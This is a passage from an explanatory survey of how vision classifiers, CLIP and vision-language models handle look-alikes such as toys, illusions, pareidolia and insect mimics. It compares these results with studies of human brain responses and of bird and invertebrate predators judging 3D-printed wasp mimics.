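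Comparing a classifier's labels across several views of the same object can expose a mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that the labels for a swimming alligator changed between unrelated categories from one frame to the next, which would be a good reason to distrust all of them. Agreement between frames is weaker evidence of a correct label than it seems, because a classifier may label a hoverfly "wasp" in every frame.

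Extra views help more if one of them shows something new. If each frame has a 30% chance of showing the antennae, five frames have an 83% chance of showing them at least once. But the system has to count each cue only once when it combines the frames, because the same bands seen five times are still one piece of evidence. In the earlier example, a frame with only the bands visible gives "wasp" a log-odds score of +2.2, and a frame that also shows the antennae gives −1.2. Averaging the scores from four frames of the first kind and one of the second gives +1.5, or an 82% probability of "wasp". Counting each cue once gives −1.2, or 23%.

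Bolya and colleagues' video model averages the embeddings of eight frames, which could dilute a brief glimpse of the antennae in much the same way. Averaging also discards the order of the frames, which removes most of the information about how an animal moves. But further training on videos with their titles and descriptions raised the model's accuracy on the still pictures in ObjectNet from 85.8% to 87.1%, and left its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet almost unchanged at 83.2%.

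## Telling a real object from a toy, a statue or a chance resemblance

Extra video frames do not help a classifier that makes the same mistake on nearly all of them. Xi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bio-Inspired Adversarial Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*, filmed three flapping-wing robots with the same shape but different paint. One had a black body and orange wings with black stripes, like a butterfly's. Another was black with a few white dots. The third kept its original white-winged design, with some black dots added.

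The researchers first labelled the frames with Inception V3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The network had no label for such a robot, and the labels it gave included butterfly, necklace, umbrella and bow tie. The researchers then retrained it on nine categories, including bird, butterfly and robot. Each time, they used frames of two of the robots for the robot category and tested the network on frames of the third.

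| Robot tested | Frames | Labelled "butterfly" | Labelled "robot" | Other labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| orange | 240 | 233 | 7 | 0 |
| white | 264 | 182 | 82 | 0 |
| black | 203 | 1 | 195 | 7 |

The robots had the same shape, so the paint probably caused most of the difference. But there was only one video of each robot, and the lighting or viewing angle could have varied too. Xi and colleagues describe the painted robots as an attack, but they did not compute the paint to fool a particular network, and people can see the resemblance to a butterfly. The robots are therefore closer to look-alikes than to adversarial examples.

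A person would probably call the orange machine a robot painted like a butterfly, but none of the nine labels fits that description. CLIP compares pictures with sentences, so a user can at least ask whether something is real or only looks real.

### Asking with a pair of prompts

Cohen and colleagues tested CLIP on their RoLA ("Real or Lookalike") collection, which has about 1,200 images in 16 categories: twelve kinds of animal, plus bikes, cars, houses and airplanes. About 500 show the real thing, and the other 700 show toys, sculptures, drawings and chance resemblances. The researchers varied the materials, colours, viewpoints and lighting so that no single cue would be enough to tell the real thing from a lookalike. The alligator statues, for instance, come in several colours and finishes.

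For each category, they wrote one prompt for the real thing and one for a look-alike. The program picked the prompt whose embedding had the higher cosine similarity to the picture's embedding.

The program receives the category in advance (for example, "dog"), so it only has to decide whether a picture shows a real dog or something that looks like one.

The wording made a large difference. These are some of the results when the prompt for the real thing was "A photo of a real dog", or the equivalent for another category:

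| Prompt for the look-alike | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| An image of an object that looks like a dog | 81% |
| A photo of an object that looks like a dog | 77% |
| An artificial dog | 74% |
| An image of a dog look-alike | 64% |
| A photo of a dog pareidolia | 59% |

A program that always answered "look-alike" would be right about 58% of the time, because that is the share of look-alikes in the collection. The worst prompts were therefore almost useless. "Pareidolia" is a rare word in captions, which may be why the prompt using it did so badly.

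### Subtracting the real from the look-alike

Cohen and colleagues then looked for the distinction in the image embeddings. For each category $k$, they averaged the embeddings of the look-alikes, averaged those of the real things, and subtracted:

$$d_k = \bar{e}_{\text{look-alike},k} - \bar{e}_{\text{real},k}$$

The result is a direction that leads from real to look-alike within that category. To test whether it carries over to other things, they left out the category under test and averaged the rest. With $K$ categories in total,

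$$\hat{d}^{(-k)} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i \neq k} d_i$$

CLIP ViT-B/32, the version they used, has 512 numbers in each embedding. An invented example with two numbers shows the method. Suppose that the researchers want to test dogs and have only cats and cars to learn from:

| Category | Average real | Average look-alike | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (4, 1) | (3, 3) | (−1, 2) |
| car | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | (1, 2) |

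The average difference is (0, 2). The changes in the first number depended on the category and cancel out, while the second number changed by the same amount in both categories. A photograph of a real dog at (4, 3) has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with this direction, and a toy dog at (3, 4) has 0.8. A cut-off of 0.7 separates them, even though no dogs were used to calculate the direction.

On RoLA, this method was right 87.82% of the time, with a cut-off of 0.22. The researchers got their best results by mixing the direction into the text embedding $p$ of a single prompt:

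$$\tilde{p} = (1-\alpha)\,p - \alpha\,\hat{d}^{(-k)}$$

Subtracting the direction moves a prompt for a real dog further from look-alikes. The program labels a picture "real" if it is similar enough to the shifted prompt. Accuracy reached about 95% at $\alpha \approx 0.75$, when most of the weight was on the direction. Without the shift, a single prompt for the real thing reached at most 69%. Shifting pairs of prompts also helped. It raised the accuracy of a pair that used the word "pareidolia" from 61% to 94%, so an awkward choice of words did little harm after the shift.

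### Whether the words were the obstacle

These results suggest that CLIP's embeddings contain the distinction but that prompts are a poor way to extract it. However, the direction had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers computed it from 830 labelled images and tuned its cut-off. The pair of prompts used no labelled examples, and each image was simply assigned to the prompt with the higher similarity.

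That rule alone can cause errors. In the two-number example, suppose that the prompt "real dog" lies at (24, 7) and "looks like a dog" at (4, 3):

| Picture | Similarity to "real dog" | Similarity to "looks like a dog" | Lead of the look-alike prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| real dog, at (4, 3) | 0.936 | 1.000 | 0.064 |
| toy dog, at (3, 4) | 0.800 | 0.960 | 0.160 |

The program labels both pictures look-alikes. But the look-alike prompt leads by much more for the toy, so a rule requiring a lead of at least 0.1 would get both right. Cohen and colleagues did not report results for unshifted pairs with a tuned cut-off like this, so part of the gap between 81% and 88% could come from the rule rather than the words.

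Tuning probably did little to inflate the 88%, because a single cut-off has little room to fit the peculiarities of 1,200 images. The 95% is the best result over several prompts, step sizes and cut-offs, so it is more likely to shrink on new pictures. (The paper's record of these settings is also unreliable. For the pair of prompts that scored 81%, one table gives the best step size as 0.4 and another gives 0.04.)

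### What else the direction could be measuring

Testing on a category that contributed nothing to the direction rules out that the program merely learned what toy dogs look like, but the direction could still measure a material or a style of picture. Plastic looks much the same in a toy dog and a toy alligator, and pencil drawings of a car and a horse have much in common. A direction from photographs to drawings would identify the drawings in all 16 categories. A better test would leave out one kind of look-alike, for example by computing the direction from toys and drawings and trying it on tree trunks that resemble animals. The published results do not give separate accuracies for each kind of look-alike.

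A direction that mainly tracked plastic, stone and pencil would correctly class a hoverfly as real, because a hoverfly is a living insect with an insect's surface. But that would not stop a classifier from mistaking this mimic for a wasp.

The images could also differ in ways that nobody can see. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, trained simple classifiers to predict technical details of a picture from the embeddings of 47 vision networks. For some of the networks trained on images and text, as CLIP is, the classifiers identified how strongly a picture had been compressed, sharpened or resized more than 80% of the time. Guessing would be right 17% of the time for compression and 33% for the other two. Even with 95% of each picture covered, the classifiers identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time for every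 network of this kind, compared with 11% for guessing.

Cohen and colleagues gathered their images from public repositories and search engines. If most of the real animals came from photographers' pages and most of the toys from shops, the two groups would have been edited and compressed differently. Those differences would appear in every category, so averaging across categories would not remove them. Ramos and colleagues found that traces of such processing can raise or lower accuracy on ordinary categories, depending on whether they coincide with the labels. Nobody has checked whether these traces contribute to the RoLA result.

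The program may get some answers right without detecting a resemblance. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) used pictures in which the elements of a scene form a larger shape, and CLIP ViT-B/32 mostly grouped them by scene, not by shape. If CLIP treats a rock shaped like an elephant as just a rock, the picture will have a low similarity to "a photo of a real elephant", and the program will answer "look-alike". It would give the same answer for a rock that looks like nothing in particular. Adding such ordinary objects to RoLA, with "neither" as a third answer, would show whether the program recognises a resemblance or only the absence of a real elephant.

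The direction worked with one small version of CLIP, but larger models might give different results. RoLA has 16 categories, four of which are not animals, and averages about 75 images per category, so a few unusual categories could noticeably change the overall figures.

### Searching and captioning

The researchers also used the direction to search Conceptual 12M, a collection of captioned pictures from the web. They retrieved the five pictures closest to each prompt, before and after shifting it. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge whether each picture showed a real example, a look-alike or something else. Each picture received five judgements. The table shows how often the search returned the intended kind of picture.

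| Prompt | Intended kind | Original prompt | Shifted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photo of a real dog | real | 66% | 83% |
| A photo of a dog | real | 54% | 86% |
| dog | real | 23% | 78% |
| An image of a look-like dog | look-alike | 60% | 67% |
| An image of a dog look-alike | look-alike | 37% | 72% |
| A photo of a dog pareidolia | look-alike | 18% | 38% |

A drawing of a dog is a reasonable result for someone who types "dog", so the 23% for a bare category name is less of a failure than it seems. The improvement for "a photo of a real dog" is better evidence because that request is unambiguous.

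The margins of error are probably too narrow. The researchers give a margin of about five percentage points either way for the 66% result. But the test used only 80 pictures, five in each of 16 categories, which would give a margin of about ten points. A five-point margin fits nearly 400 observations, as if each worker's judgement counted separately. The gains for prompts about real things are large enough to remain convincing with wider margins, but the rise from 60% to 67% is not.

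In another test, the researchers moved the embeddings of retrieved pictures along the direction in small steps and noted each time the closest match changed. When they started from look-alikes and moved towards real objects, about half of the matches were real after one change, and nearly all were after three. Moving too far retrieved pictures from other categories. The workers disagreed most about closely related species, such as dogs and wolves or pigs and warthogs.

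The researchers also fed shifted embeddings to a program that writes captions. The unshifted embedding of a photograph of a real spider produced "A close-up of a spider's web". Adding the direction three times changed the caption to "This is a sculpture of a spider", while subtracting it gave "Close up of a jumping spider". The direction can therefore control the caption, but the caption is correct only if someone already knows whether to add or subtract it. The researchers published only four examples, so we also can't tell how often the method works. A fairer test would use the 88% classifier to decide whether to add or subtract the direction, then count how many captions improved.

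### Plastic copies in front of the same camera

Photographing real things and copies with the same equipment removes many of the differences that might affect RoLA. In *Fake or Real, Can Robots Tell?*, Tavella, Drinkwater and Cangelosi (2025) used a camera on a robot arm to photograph ten real tools and ten 3D-printed plastic objects from above. They then asked eight vision-language models for short descriptions.

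All eight models scored lower on the plastic objects by CIDEr, which measures how well a caption's wording matches a human one. The average for Qwen 2.5 VL, the best model on real tools, fell from 1.43 to 0.60, and BLIP-2's from 0.94 to 0.13. But with only ten objects in each group and scores that varied widely between them, Qwen's drop could easily be chance. Four of the eight models scored higher on the plastic objects by ROUGE, a simpler measure of word overlap. The groups also contained different kinds of objects. The real tools included a multimeter and tweezers, while six of the ten printed plastic objects were nuts and bolts, which may be harder to recognise from above in any material.

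One model called a black plastic wing nut a filled chocolate, and another called a black plastic bolt "a firearm with a dark finish". The concern in RoLA is that a program will mistake a copy for the real thing. These models instead failed to recognise what the copy represented, and the one shown the bolt named something much more alarming.

### Evidence that a model holds but does not use

If CLIP's embeddings contain more information than a prompt extracts, a language model connected to a similar vision network might also leave some information unused. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how often this happens in LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using questions about the colour, material or shape of objects in over 6,000 ordinary photographs.

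These models convert a picture into visual tokens and pass them to the language model ahead of the question. Each token is a list of numbers that represents one part of the picture. At every layer of the language model, the researchers converted the tokens covering the object into a ranking of words. If the object was yellow, they measured how often "yellow" ranked above the other colours. A simple classifier, or probe, combined the results from all the layers to detect whether evidence of the colour was present. A second probe checked for evidence of the object itself.

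Among the questions that LLaVA answered wrongly, the probes found the necessary evidence in 84.4%. For Qwen the figure was 70.0%. Probes make mistakes too, for instance by guessing that a fire engine is red, so the researchers also calculated a lower limit. They ran the probes on versions of the pictures with less visible evidence, as happens when an object is blurry or partly covered. They assumed that when a model truly lacks the evidence, the probes report none at least as often as they do on these degraded pictures. If $\mu$ is the true share of errors with the evidence present, then

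$$1 - \mu \;\le\; \frac{P(\text{none found in the original})}{P(\text{none found in the degraded version})}$$

For LLaVA, the numerator is 15.6%. If the denominator were about 69%, at most 22.5% of the errors would lack the evidence, so at least 77.5% would have it. The researchers report that lower bound for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

They also tried to make the models use the evidence by increasing attention to the part of the picture showing the object. This corrected errors twice as often when the probes had found evidence as when they had not. This result is the best support for their account because it does not depend only on what a probe can detect.

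But their photographs were not chosen to be misleading. A probe that guesses "metal" for any hammer will usually be right about ordinary tools and wrong about toy ones. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites work showing that probes can exaggerate how much of a model's information comes from the picture, unless researchers repeat the measurement with the picture removed. The language model is not always the weaker component, though. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) found that language models can make up for weak visual features. When they limited how visual tokens could draw on one another in three models built on CLIP, performance largely recovered.

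### Telling a model to look at the shape

A user who suspects that a surface has misled a model could ask the model to pay attention to shape. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues tested such instructions in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), using the cue-conflict images of 2018, such as the cat with an elephant's skin.

The vision-language models had a shape bias of 52.9% to 73.8% when asked a neutral question with 16 possible answers. The CLIP network that many of them contain had a shape bias of about 60%, compared with 22% for ResNet-50 and 96% for people. Connecting a language model changed the vision network's shape bias by between −9.5 and +7.4 points. Asking for a short description instead of a choice from a list made little difference on average.

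Instructions had a limited effect. For one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, the most effective prompts produced a shape bias as low as 49% and as high as 72%, with little loss of accuracy. An automated search had found some of those prompts by trying them on the test images, so the range might be narrower on other pictures. Asking for texture generally changed the answers more than asking for shape, partly because the models already favoured shape. Instructions also had a limited effect on people, who still had a shape bias of about 70% when told to ignore shape in the original experiment.

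The models' confidence was also uninformative, because they put nearly all of it on one answer. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the two highest-ranked answers included both the shape and the texture only 17.7% of the time, so the second-ranked answer usually didn't show that the picture also resembled something else. If the same is true of natural look-alikes, refusing to answer when confidence is low would catch few of them. But these images are a poor guide to natural look-alikes, because their shape and texture cues are both artificial.

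### Photographs that mislead people at first

ImageNet-A contains photographs that misled a network, while two tests from 2026 use photographs of real scenes that mislead people, at least briefly. For *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?*, Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) collected 650 unedited photographs. Three people gave their first impressions of each picture, and the researchers kept it only if those impressions matched the mistake documented for that picture.

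They sorted the photographs by the cause of the confusion. The look-alikes are in the "associative" group, which consists of objects whose shape, texture or arrangement resembles something familiar. The other groups involve misleading shadows, perspective, backgrounds or hidden parts.

| Model | Look-alikes | All photographs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.0% | 59.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 61.4% |
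| Seed-2.0 | 64.7% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3.5, largest version | 61.9% | 57.3% |
| InternVL3.5, largest version | 48.1% | 47.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 36.9% | 33.3% |

The stronger models did better on look-alikes than on the other illusions, but still got about a third of the questions wrong. The scores don't measure how many look-alikes a model recognised, because about two-fifths of the questions had yes-or-no answers, which a model can guess. In another fifth, the model was told both the illusion and the truth and had only to explain them.

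One photograph showed a van with a grey convertible painted on its side. When the researchers asked whether a real grey convertible was present, even the most advanced models struggled. When they asked for a general description of a picture, roughly 30% to 60% of the answers, depending on the model, neither fell for the illusion nor explained it. Most of these answers described less important parts of the scene, so a check that only counted false statements would pass them. Models can also recognise a resemblance but name the wrong one. *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (2026) found that several models answered "Human" for face-like objects that people read as animals or cartoons.

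*Beyond What Meets the Eye* (Yang, Xiong et al., 2026) uses 904 photographs in which a scene is not as it appears. Some show look-alikes, while others involve the size or position of objects, or contact between them. In one photograph, the surface of the milk in a full mug looks like the base of an upturned mug. When asked how to put a straw in the mug, a model that makes this mistake gives a plan that starts with turning the mug over.

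| Model | True or false | Open questions | Planning actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% | 85.5% | 63.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.3% | 69.6% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 50.5% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 58.0% | 59.6% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning | 56.4% | 55.8% | 57.0% |

Gemini's lead may partly reflect how the test was written and marked. Another Gemini model drafted the questions and the explanations of each illusion, which people then corrected. It also marked the plans and the answers to open questions. Models from the same family might score higher because they handle its phrasing better or because their interpretation of a scene matches its own. The planning scores are less precise than the others because they come from only 107 tasks.

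Longer reasoning helped GPT-5.5 with planning, but on the true-or-false and open questions it did worse at the highest reasoning setting than at the medium one. Zhao and colleagues also found mixed results on their yes-or-no questions, where reasoning raised GPT-5.5's score from 64.5% to 68.2% but lowered the largest Qwen3.5's from 68.0% to 64.7%. Reasoning can help a model work out that a flat, painted car has no depth, but it can't recover a detail the model missed in the picture, and it can lead the model to defend its first impression plausibly.

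### Shapes that appear when the picture shrinks

Current models have particular trouble with pictures in which large letters or objects are hidden among smaller details. *SemVink* (2025) tested vision-language models on 112 synthetic pictures of this kind. The models recognised at most six of the hidden items, even with hints. When the researchers shrank the pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels, accuracy rose to between 91% and 100%. Shrinking removes the small details and leaves the broad pattern of light and dark, which contains the hidden shape. *SMSP* (2026) reports that presenting pictures at several scales improved every model tested, without retraining.

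These pictures are artificial, but the results suggest a quick way to check for some chance resemblances, such as a hillside that looks like a face only from a distance. For many other look-alikes, shrinking the image would make mistakes more likely. The seams on a toy dog and the antennae on a hoverfly would disappear at 32 pixels, while the misleading outline or bands would remain. A system that compared several scales would detect that its answers disagreed, but it would still need a way to choose between them.

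## How people and birds judge look-alikes

Someone who sees a face in a hillside usually knows it is a hillside, so people can also reach two answers about the same picture. Brain recordings suggest that different stages of vision may favour different answers. A bird looking at an insect has to act on one answer, by either attacking the insect or leaving it alone.

### A cow, a mug and a cow-shaped mug

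*The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy* (Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) separated what an object is from what it looks like, using nine sets of three pictures. Each set had an animal, an ordinary object, and a look-alike, which was the same kind of object but resembled the animal. One set showed a cow, a mug and a cow-shaped mug, and another a butterfly, an earring and a butterfly-shaped earring.

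Volunteers arranged all 27 pictures on a screen, putting similar ones close together. The researchers also ran the pictures through VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, and measured how much each network's 1,000 output scores differed from picture to picture. Both methods gave a dissimilarity for each of the 351 pairs. They then compared these figures with two ideal patterns, an animacy pattern that groups the look-alikes with the objects and an appearance pattern that groups them with the animals.

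For a single set, with invented measurements, the comparison looks like this (0 means alike and 1 means different):

| Pair | Animacy pattern | Appearance pattern | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| cow and mug | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| cow and cow mug | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| mug and cow mug | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

The measurements have a correlation of 0.99 with the animacy pattern and −0.38 with the appearance pattern, so this imaginary network groups the cow mug with the mug. The actual correlations were:

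| | Animacy pattern | Appearance pattern |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| VGG-19 | 0.73 | −0.04 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.55 | −0.01 |

People mostly sorted by what the objects were, but the likeness to animals also affected their arrangements. The networks' final scores showed no effect of this likeness.

The volunteers' brain activity gave a different result. In a scanner, they saw each picture for 1.5 seconds and judged either whether it showed a living animal or whether it looked like one. Bracci and colleagues focused on the ventral occipitotemporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain important for recognising objects. Activity there fitted the appearance pattern better than the animacy pattern, even when the volunteers were judging whether the picture showed a living animal. In the front part of the region, activity for a duck-shaped kettle was similar to activity for a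 duck, but not reliably similar to activity for an ordinary kettle.

This complicates the view that only machines are fooled by appearance. Part of the human visual system grouped a mug with cows, while two ordinary ImageNet networks grouped it with mugs. But the volunteers weren't fooled in the sense of giving wrong answers. Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023), in *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, showed the same pictures to 30 people for half a second each while recording the electrical activity of their brains. For most of the period between 80 and 272 milliseconds after a look-alike appeared, the response to it was harder to tell from the response to an animal than from the response to an object. Yet people correctly said that the look-alikes were not living animals 93.4% of the time. (That figure may be a little flattering. The researchers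 recorded only answers given after the picture had disappeared, so the fastest ones, which an early animal-like response might have influenced most, are missing.)

The networks may also have grouped look-alikes with objects for a poor reason. A cow mug has the material and size of a mug, and Bracci and colleagues found that even a comparison of raw pixels matched look-alikes to their objects but not to their animals. A network that relied on the glazed surface and ignored the cow's shape would correctly group the cow mug with an ordinary mug, but it would also label a cat with an elephant's skin "elephant".

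### Training a network to group the mug with the cow

In *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* (2024), Duyck, Costantino and colleagues tested whether a preference for texture explains the difference between networks and the brain. They expanded the collection to 99 pictures and ran it through CLIP and versions of AlexNet with different training.

| Network | Animacy pattern | Appearance pattern |
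|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, trained on ImageNet | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| trained on stylised pictures | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| trained on categories common in daily life | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| with feedback connections added | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| tuned to separate animals from objects | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| tuned on faces, bodies and objects | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| CLIP | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| tuned to class look-alikes with animals | 0.16 | 0.57 |

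Training on stylised images gives AlexNet a strong shape bias, but it hardly changed how the network grouped the look-alikes, so texture bias does not seem to be the whole explanation. However, a shape-biased network may still miss how parts fit together, as in the anagram experiment, so one that processed overall shape better might respond more to the cow.

CLIP fell halfway between the two patterns. A captioning program built on CLIP mentioned both an animal and an object for seven of the nine original look-alikes, but recognised only four as objects made to look like animals. It described another as a large owl sitting on a table.

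A network grouped the look-alikes with animals only when it was explicitly trained to. That network also matched activity in the front part of the brain region better than the standard AlexNet did, with a correlation of 0.18 compared with 0.08. Duyck and colleagues suggest that people learn the same grouping from toys and other animal-shaped objects, which infants often encounter before the real animals. The experiment shows that such training can produce the grouping, but not that children learn it this way. The researchers acknowledge that the grouping could also have evolved, because mistaking a bush for a predator is less dangerous than mistaking a predator for a bush.

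It is also unclear whether the brain region responds to features such as the cow mug's eyes and legs or to a sense that the mug is alive. In *Perceiving animacy in ‘identical’ images*, Boger and Firestone (2026) used visual anagrams to change what people saw while keeping nearly all the lower-level features constant, and found that the visual system still registered whether the object was animate. The two results are compatible, since an anagram seen as a dog also looks like a dog. The cow mug adds a case where people know that what looks like an animal isn't one.

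### Faces in things

Pareidolia, which supplied some of the look-alikes in the RoLA collection, also produces a fast response in the brain. *Rapid and dynamic processing of face pareidolia in the human brain* (Wardle, Taubert and colleagues, 2020) used 32 photographs of objects that seem to have faces, 32 of similar objects that do not, and 32 of human faces. People rated from 0 to 10 how easily they could see a face in them. The average rating was 6.3 for the face-like objects, 0.7 for the similar objects and almost 10 for the human faces.

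The researchers then showed each photograph to 22 people for 200 milliseconds while measuring the magnetic fields their brains produced. A program trained on these measurements was best at telling the illusory faces from the similar objects at about 160 milliseconds, the same time as the first peak for real faces. Real faces produced a second peak at about 260 milliseconds, but illusory faces did not. By then, the brain responded to illusory faces much as it did to ordinary objects.

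The speed suggests that a coarse face detector responds first, without people having to work out that two windows could be eyes. But people still see the face after a quarter of a second, so the later change in brain activity does not mean the illusion has ended.

Whether people see a face in an object depends partly on how its parts are arranged. *Dynamic brain communication underwriting face pareidolia* reports that turning a picture upside down severely impedes the effect, although the picture still contains the same information. *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* uses a similar control for models, comparing a model's answers for a face-like region with its answers for three controls from the same photograph that lack the arrangement. If the model answers "Human" just as often for the controls, its answer does not depend on that arrangement.

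Face detectors trained on people largely ignore these illusions. For *Seeing Faces in Things* (2024), Hamilton, Stent and colleagues collected about 5,000 web images of objects with illusory faces and marked the faces. They judged 47% of the faces to be accidental, so many of the others are probably designs meant to look like faces. They also tested two versions of the RetinaFace detector after further training on different kinds of faces. The table gives average precision, which would be 100% for a perfect detector.

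| Further training | MobileNet version | ResNet-50 version |
|---|---|---|
| none | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| human faces | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| illusory faces | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| animal and illusory faces | 36.4% | 31.7% |

Hamilton and colleagues say that training on animal faces closes about half of the gap between a detector trained on human faces and one trained on illusory faces. This is true of the ResNet-50 version, but the MobileNet version closes only 29% of the gap. They suggest that people see faces in objects partly because human vision evolved to detect many kinds of animal face. The results are consistent with this, but training on any more varied set of faces might have had a similar effect. Training on blurred or otherwise corrupted pictures of human faces helped little or not at all, but other kinds of variety, such as cartoon faces, might still help.

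They also asked why faces don't appear everywhere. Suppose that a face needs one suitable feature in each of four regions (two eyes, a nose and a mouth) and no unsuitable ones. If each type of feature turns up at random $\lambda$ times per region on average, the probability of a face is

$$P = \lambda^4 e^{-16\lambda}$$

As features become more common, the first factor rises and the second falls, because unwanted features get in the way. The probability peaks at about 7 in 100,000 when $\lambda = 0.25$. It is about 0.3 in 100,000 when $\lambda = 0.05$ and about 0.01 in 100,000 when $\lambda = 1$. A blank wall has too few features to form a face, and dense gravel has too many.

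To test this, the researchers showed people images of random noise, from smooth blobs to fine grain, and asked how many faces they saw in each. People reported the most faces at a medium level of detail, and the detectors also found the most there after further training. The formula predicts such a peak for any receiver that needs several parts in the right places, so the shared peak does not show that people and detectors use the same features.

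### Great tits and 3D-printed wasps

A hoverfly's resemblance to a wasp can affect whether birds eat it. Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, tested birds with plastic insects that ranged from fly to wasp. They photographed real insects from 36 angles to build 3D models, then calculated intermediate versions in which shape, colour, pattern and size all changed in equal steps. Three series ended with the common wasp, each starting from a different fly: a non-mimic, a moderately good mimic and an accurate mimic.

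In a wood near Cambridge, researchers trained wild great tits to open small covered dishes. Dishes with a plain fly on the lid contained a mealworm, and dishes with a wasp were empty. On the first day, 53% of the first 15 dishes that birds opened at each feeder had wasps. After three weeks, the figure was 12%.

The researchers then added the intermediate insects, all with mealworms. The birds soon opened the dishes with the least wasp-like insects first. After about ten days, they opened every kind of mimic significantly earlier than the wasps, including insects that were 75% wasp. To a human eye, the best of these mimics looked more like a wasp than any living hoverfly does.

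An insect's appearance can therefore contain enough information to tell even a very good mimic from a wasp. If a classifier mislabels a clear, close photograph of an ordinary hoverfly, the resemblance alone is a poor explanation. But the birds could compare insects side by side, and opening the wrong dish wasted only a little time. A real wasp might sting, so a bird that can tell the difference might still avoid both. The experiment measured which insects the birds preferred to try first, not which ones they judged safe.

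The birds became less selective in a second experiment, where two species of wasp marked feeders without a reward and the mimics varied along a line through both species. Taylor and colleagues found that an insect halfway between the two wasps gained no extra protection from resembling both. Birds avoided it no more than an insect equally far from the nearest wasp but further from the other. The researchers suggest that the birds may have found these mimics so hard to separate that they stopped trying, in which case their performance depended on motivation as well as eyesight.

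### Colour and size before pattern and shape

Taylor and colleagues tested 30 newly hatched chicks to find out which traits mattered, varying shape, colour, pattern and size separately. The chicks first learned to expect a mealworm with a fly but not with a wasp. They then saw some of 31 insects that combined fly and wasp traits, such as one with a wasp's colours and a fly's outline.

The chicks eventually attacked everything, so the researchers measured hesitation. The median delay was 0.86 seconds for the fly and 1.28 seconds for the wasp. Colour had the clearest effect, with chicks hesitating longer at insects whose colours were closer to the wasp's. Some evidence suggested that size also had an effect, although the fly and wasp differed in length by only 2 millimetres. Pattern and shape had weaker effects.

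This ranking applies to the differences between one fly and one wasp. If a fly already had a wasp's colours, a bird would have to rely on other traits to tell them apart. The experiment also separates pattern from colour, which the usual contrast between shape and texture combines. "Pattern" meant where an insect's two main colours lay on its body, and "colour" meant what those colours were. A wasp's bands include both, but the chicks responded mainly to colour.

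Some classifiers would probably rank these traits differently. The peacock spider classifier made little use of colour, and the networks that Burgert and colleagues tested lost little accuracy without it, though they were tested on everyday things like cats and clocks. Cropping a photograph to the insect also removes the size cue.

### Mantises and spiders

Invertebrates eat hoverflies too. Taylor and colleagues gave mantises, jumping spiders and crab spiders an unpleasant experience with the plastic wasp, then showed them the series that started with the plain fly. The table gives the least wasp-like insect that was protected about as well as the wasp.

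| Predator | Individuals tested | Share of wasp needed |
|---|---|---|
| mantis | 8 | 50% |
| crab spider | 50 | about 50%, less clearly |
| jumping spider | 9 | 75% |
| great tit | wild birds at feeders | 75% was not enough |

A rough mimic might therefore survive well where mantises are the main danger and badly where birds are. But "as much protection" means the researchers found no statistically significant difference. With 3,071 presentations to great tits and only 40 to mantises, they could have detected a much smaller difference in the birds. The birds also learned from food, while the invertebrates learned from an unpleasant experience, and the researchers warn that such different animals are hard to compare.

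### The same hoverfly from nine angles

Predators do not always see insects from above, the angle shown in most photographs and field guides. In *How does viewing angle affect the perceived accuracy of Batesian mimicry*, Baker, Taylor and colleagues (2024) photographed wasps, bees, hoverflies and other flies from nine angles. Like the butterfly questionnaire, their online survey used people as a substitute for birds. Each of the 146 participants saw insects from only one angle and answered 30 questions of the form "Is this a wasp?" or "Is this a bee?"

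Accuracy ranged from 79% to 90% depending on the angle. The effect of angle varied between species. People mistook *Eristalis tenax*, a hoverfly that mimics honeybees, for a bee 20% to 40% of the time depending on the angle, but the angle made little difference for its relative *Eristalis pertinax*. Only about 10 to 20 people saw each angle, so some of the variation could come from differences between the groups.

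The participants had no time limit and saw after each answer whether it was right. Their accuracy rose from 81.4% on the first five questions to 86.3% on the last five. Classifiers normally get no such feedback during testing, so their scores would be more comparable with people's accuracy on the early questions.

A single accuracy figure for a mimic can therefore be misleading, for classifiers as well as people. If the training photographs mostly show insects from above, a classifier may do badly on camera-trap photographs taken from the side. The survey did not test this, but its nine sets of photographs would be a good way to do so.

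### Matching the conditions

The time allowed can change people's answers. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed people pictures for less than a tenth of a second, followed by visual noise, and asked them to choose between two categories such as cat and dog. People made more mistakes on pictures altered to fool a group of neural networks than on pictures with the same alterations flipped upside down. The flipped alterations disturb a picture about as much, so the extra mistakes were not just due to poor image quality.

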